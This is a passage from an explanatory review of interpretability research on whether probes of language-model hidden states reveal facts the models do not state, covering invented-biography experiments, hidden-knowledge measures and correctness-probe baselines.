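No study has done the same for an attribute that the prompt doesn't ask for. A researcher could test this with calcium (group 2, atomic number 20) and bromine (group 17, atomic number 35), since neither element's group number matches its atomic number. The first step would be to find directions that, when exchanged between the two elements in prompts about group, change the model's answer for calcium from 2 to 17. The researcher could then exchange the same directions in prompts about atomic number, at a middle layer where a probe can still read the group. If the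 model still answered 20 for calcium, the group would be present but irrelevant to that answer. If the answer moved towards 35, the model might be using the group to work out the atomic number, or the directions might encode the element's identity.

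## Facts a probe can read and facts the model can state

A model may answer a question wrongly even when a probe picks out the right answer. It may also reproduce a text word for word yet fail to answer questions about it. Some researchers conclude that models hold much more knowledge than they state, while others find that most of this supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in the output.

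### Invented biographies

It is hard to establish which facts an ordinary model's training text contained and how it worded them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which are independent of each other, and the employer's city, which is determined by the employer.

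They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. When each person had one biography, with the six sentences always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Its accuracy was highest, at 33%, on birth dates, which always came right after the name.

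To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the final layer's hidden state just before the first attribute in the biography. By that point the model has read only the name and a few words such as "was born on". The table compares the probe for birth city with the model's answers to questions about all six attributes.

| Biographies of each person | Probe for birth city | Answers to questions |
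|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| One, with shuffled sentences | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 44.6% | 41% |
| Five orders, with the same wording | 58.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 100% | 96.6% |

The second row looks like an exception because shuffling puts the birth city first in a sixth of the biographies, and in those the model is about to write it. Those biographies account for 16.7 of the 19.2 points. In the rest, the probe was right only about 3% of the time, close to the 2.5% it would get by always giving the most common answer.

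When probes received only the person's name, their accuracy also closely tracked the accuracy of the model's answers across the training sets. In this setting, a model can learn to answer questions about an attribute if a probe can read the attribute at the name, and mostly can't otherwise.

Allen-Zhu and Li call these probes "nearly linear" because they also train a small adjustment to the model's token embeddings, which gives the probes more freedom than an ordinary linear probe. But the same probes stayed near the baseline on the model trained on single biographies, so the extra freedom can't explain why they reached almost 100% on the model trained on varied ones.

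The model trained on single biographies could complete the text, so it had stored the facts. It seems to have tied each attribute to the preceding sentences instead of to the name. A probe's failure at the entity's name is therefore poor evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

This model also provides a version of test A in which the relationships between attributes are known. A retrained probe again looks for an attribute the text doesn't call for. It could read that attribute only when the one the text did call for determined it. Where the text called for the employer, a probe for the employer's city was right 69.1% of the time, up from 13.0% one sentence earlier. Where the text called for the university, a probe for the major was right 5.4% of the time, against a baseline of 4.0%.

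In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, by contrast, probes could read the first token of all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had given any of them. The name alone makes the attributes available, so a successful probe on a prompt about one attribute would not show that recalling that attribute had brought up the others.

How a model stores facts about one person also depends on what it reads about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with varied biographies and fine-tuned the model only on questions about that group. Accuracy for the original group, who still had a single biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%.

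Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with Llama 3.2 3B, already pretrained on ordinary text. Fine-tuning it on invented biographies and then on questions about half of the people gave 35.9% accuracy on questions about the other half. Mixing the biographies and questions during fine-tuning gave 74.7%. Both versions could still complete about 97% of the biographies, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

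In the two-stage model, accuracy fell from 78.9% for the birth date, which came first in each biography, to 16.4% for the employer, which came fifth. Blood type came last but reached 31.3%, probably because there are only eight blood types.

Zhang and colleagues then trained one probe for a person's job on biographies and another on questions, and tested each on hidden states from both. In the two-stage model, the same probe's accuracy differed substantially between questions and full biographies. When they cut the biography down to the sentence about the job, the difference fell below 10 points. The preceding sentences therefore caused more of the difference than the change from statement to question did.

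Some of the mismatch came from how the information was encoded. At layer 24 of 28, the two probes' accuracies differed by about 20 points on the same biography states, so missing information can't explain the difference.

### Evidence for hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that ordinary models hold but don't express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method separates correct answers from incorrect ones:

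K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe that uses the hidden state after a question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, with and without an adjustment for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

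The table shows three of Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Proposed answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
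| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two answers are correct and four are incorrect, which makes eight pairs. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the others, although the model would usually answer "BMW".

The probe gave the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

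The practical benefit was smaller. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only half a percentage point over choosing its most probable answer. K counts every incorrect answer that ranks below a correct one, whereas choosing an answer succeeds only if a correct one ranks first.

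The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions, and Gekhman and colleagues did not compare it with a classifier given only the text. Such a classifier could learn, for instance, that the right manufacturer often shares a word with the product's name, as "Volvo Buses" does with "Volvo B58". Zhong and colleagues could predict 62% of the manufacturers in their data from names alone. But the probe also did better on spouses, record labels and authors, where names should help less.

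The researchers could also run a control for the answers that the model never generated, by adding to each list a wrong answer from another question in the dataset, such as a different author. If the probe often ranked that answer first too, its ranking might depend on how the dataset's answers are worded.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used a less formal standard, asking whether a probe can distinguish the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The team found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as a city's name within a longer sentence. They also used a probe to choose among 30 generated answers, and in some cases it chose the correct answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

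In both studies the probe reads a state that already contains a proposed answer, so it tests recognition. Recognising "Volvo Buses" as the right answer is easier than producing it. A probe that reads magnesium's group before the text mentions it tests recall.

### Answers that are decodable but not selected

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, look for the answer before the model has produced any of it. They define two measurable properties instead of using the word "knowledge". An answer is *readable* if decoding the middle layers ranks its first token above up to eight decoys, which are answers to other questions about the same relation. It is *written* if that token ranks first among the words and numbers the model could produce next.

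The researchers tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 500 questions each, and repeated the tests on five Qwen3 models. To avoid depending on one method, they decoded the answer in three ways: with the model's own output layer, with that layer plus a correction fitted for each depth, and with a trained probe. They also trained a control probe on random labels. All three methods recovered the correct answer in a substantial fraction of the cases where the model chose a different one.

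Their explanation depends on the margin between the correct token and its strongest rival:

margin = (baseline score of answer − baseline score of rival) + (added score of answer − added score of rival)

A token's score is the sum of a baseline, which comes from the average hidden state across all the questions, and an added score, which comes from the particular question. Suppose someone was born in Graz but the model answers "Vienna". Suppose also that the baselines are 3 for Graz and 6 for Vienna, and that the question adds 4 to Graz and 2 to Vienna. Graz's margin over Vienna is then (3 − 6) + (4 − 2) = −1. The question adds 2 more to Graz than to Vienna, but Vienna's baseline is 3 higher. Ruscio and Thompson link this difference in baselines to how common each token is.

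In most of the models, raising the answer's score to the level typical of successful answers made the correct first token rank highest in most of the failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so a wrong first token was rarely the only problem.

Ranking the correct answer above eight decoys is also a modest standard. A random ranking would put it first 11% of the time. A model that associates a person's name with Austria could rank Graz above eight cities outside Austria without having stored the birthplace. The decoys may not include Vienna, which the model wrongly ranks above Graz.

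Ruscio and Thompson also corrected an error in an earlier version, which had normalised the final hidden state twice. The faulty state reproduced the model's top token in 16–88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96–100% after the correction. Any study that compares a probe with the output should check how often the final state reproduces the model's top token, because misreading the output makes the probe look better than it is.

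### Storage and recall

Calderon and colleagues argue that frontier models have encoded nearly all the facts in the paper's benchmark and that recall is the main bottleneck. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually succeeds on at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia context. They count it as known only if the model usually succeeds on all four questions about it, two asking for the fact's object and two for its subject.

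These different requirements alone produce a gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any one of the six tasks, independently of the others. It would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of them. That is similar to the reported results, in which frontier models encoded 95–98% and failed to recall 25–33%. In practice, results for the same fact are not independent, which makes this effect smaller, but the two percentages are still not directly comparable.

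Other results don't depend on this difference. Models did worse when a question reversed the direction of a fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played it. On multiple-choice questions, they did no worse with the reversed version, so they seem to recognise many answers they fail to produce. Step-by-step reasoning also recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, although the models may have inferred some of those answers from other facts.

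*On the Tip of the Tongue* by Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), a different paper with the same main title as Ruscio and Thompson's, also suggests that the first token matters. Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected 40–50% of the errors in 13 of the models and a smaller share in the three weakest. A random first token lowered accuracy.

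The first token also gives away part of the answer, so a correction doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones of the same answer type and similar prior probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, even when the correct token was not among their own top candidates. This provides evidence of stored knowledge without using a probe, but the models could rarely produce the correct first token without help.

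### How much the output already reveals

The strongest reply to these claims is *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), in which Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time when tested on kinds of argument absent from its training data.

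The model's scores for "YES" and "NO" also reflect this knowledge, so it isn't hidden. The "YES" score minus the "NO" score ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, without a probe. The model always answered "YES" because this difference was always positive. Moving the cut-off, using one number fitted on other kinds of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B model, the probe beat the output scores by less than one percentage point.

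A badly placed cut-off can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. K compares answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every answer's score wouldn't change K. Their external scores also include the probability of "True", which is close to Villuri's measure. Some information is missing from the output scores in both studies, but Gekhman and colleagues find more missing.

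Villuri and colleagues also tested the more usual setting, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether that answer is correct. They compared the probe with ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. With correctness judged by keyword overlap, the text features scored 0.870 (0.5 is chance) and the probe 0.856. With stricter labels from two AI judges, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 in the 4B model. Adding the hidden state to the features didn't help.

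The models in this test wrote logical conclusions and often failed by leaving them unfinished. An unfinished answer is easy to recognize from its text, whereas a wrong birthplace looks much like a right one. The result may therefore not apply to short factual answers, but it does show why studies of those answers need a text-only baseline.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported a much larger advantage for hidden states on multiple-choice questions. Their method subtracts the average hidden state for a question with its wrong answers from the state for the same question with its correct answer, then averages this difference over 50 questions to get a direction. It selects the option whose state extends furthest along that direction.

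Across five models, this method beat the output probabilities by up to 32 points on the science and general-knowledge benchmarks ARC-Challenge and MMLU. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the advantage was 38–52 points. A direction found on ARC-Challenge also worked on related subjects in MMLU, but not on TruthfulQA. In two of the three models compared, the directions for the three benchmarks were nearly perpendicular.

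The comparison with the output had weaknesses. The direction was learned from 50 labelled examples, while the output score used none. The output score was the probability of each option's text, which depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the answer is right. This is a particular problem on TruthfulQA, where the misconception may be what people usually write. True answers on that test might also share a style, such as denying a popular claim, and a method could learn that style from 50 examples.

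Other studies find that hidden states add something to the output, but usually not much:

- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence of the output removed 60% of the probe's signal on average across 14 models.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used the output. The chance of ranking a correct and an incorrect response in the right order rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether identifiers exist, where the detector was already near the maximum, it rose by less than half a point.
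- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with features of the prompt, including the question's category. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 points at most, and made it 2.5 points worse on obscure questions.

The last of these studies suggests a reason. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question, so its hidden states must encode the refusal, but they need not encode whether an answer is true, because that depends on the world.

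### Correctness probes on other datasets

Correctness probes often fail on new data, which makes it less likely that they read a general representation of truth. Orgad and colleagues found that theirs generalised poorly across datasets. Servedio (2025) objects that earlier studies often relied on artificial datasets, and that results on these may not extend to text that models write themselves. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that a fixed probe's reading on Qwen2.5-7B changed with the answer the model kept during a conversation.

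One cause of these failures is that a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers can exploit cues such as answer length. Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with the right and the wrong word, so neither the answer nor the added word alone was enough to predict the label.

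They trained these probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one was 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval but 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, which covers more obscure entities. Small neural networks beat conventional correctness probes in five of the six tests.

The neural networks also beat linear probes in five of the six. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal, but their labelling scheme may explain the gap. The label is true when the answer is correct and the added word is "True", or when the answer is wrong and the added word is "False". This is the opposite of XOR, which a linear probe can't calculate from the two features separately. Even if a model encoded correctness perfectly along one direction, a linear probe would fail on these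 labels unless the model had also combined correctness with the added word.

### Attributes that a model doesn't state

A probe can decode an attribute that the model hasn't stated simply because the prompt didn't ask for it. For example, reading magnesium's group from a prompt about its atomic number doesn't conflict with the model's answer of 12. To find out whether the model has trouble recalling the group, a researcher has to ask for it, preferably in several wordings, and compare the answers with the probe's predictions for the same elements.

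The informative cases are those where the model is wrong and the probe is right, but any imperfect probe can be expected to produce a few. If a model is right about 90% of facts, a probe is right about 60%, and their errors are independent, the probe will be right and the model wrong on 6% of the facts. The probe's accuracy on the facts the model gets wrong therefore needs its own baseline. Suppose a model gets the country wrong for 300 landmarks and a probe gets 90 of them right. If a classifier that sees only the landmarks' names gets 80 right, the probe has found little that the model failed to state.

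*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on a language model's hidden states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. The advantage was greatest for less common statistics, and it appeared in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering.

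The linear model also learns the typical size and range of a statistic from the labelled examples, which the language model may get wrong even if it ranks the places correctly. The study reports that its method can be more accurate than the written answers without any labels for the target statistic. That result is harder to attribute to calibration on the target, but economic statistics are often correlated. Places with high incomes tend to have high house prices, so information about one can be used to estimate the other.

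If a probe beats suitable baselines on entities it wasn't trained on, and the prompt doesn't give the attribute away, the model's weights must supply some information related to the attribute. This is evidence that the model stores the attribute, or perhaps only something correlated with it. It doesn't show that the model could state the value if asked, or that the model is withholding it.

Lei and Cooper noted that Llama 2 7B sometimes gets facts about elements beyond the fiftieth wrong, so the periodic table offers a direct test. A researcher could train a probe to predict an element's group using the first 50 elements, then apply it to the heavier elements whose group the model gets wrong. If the probe were right much more often than both a rule based on neighbouring elements and the model's second choice, it would be reading information that the model does not use in its answer.
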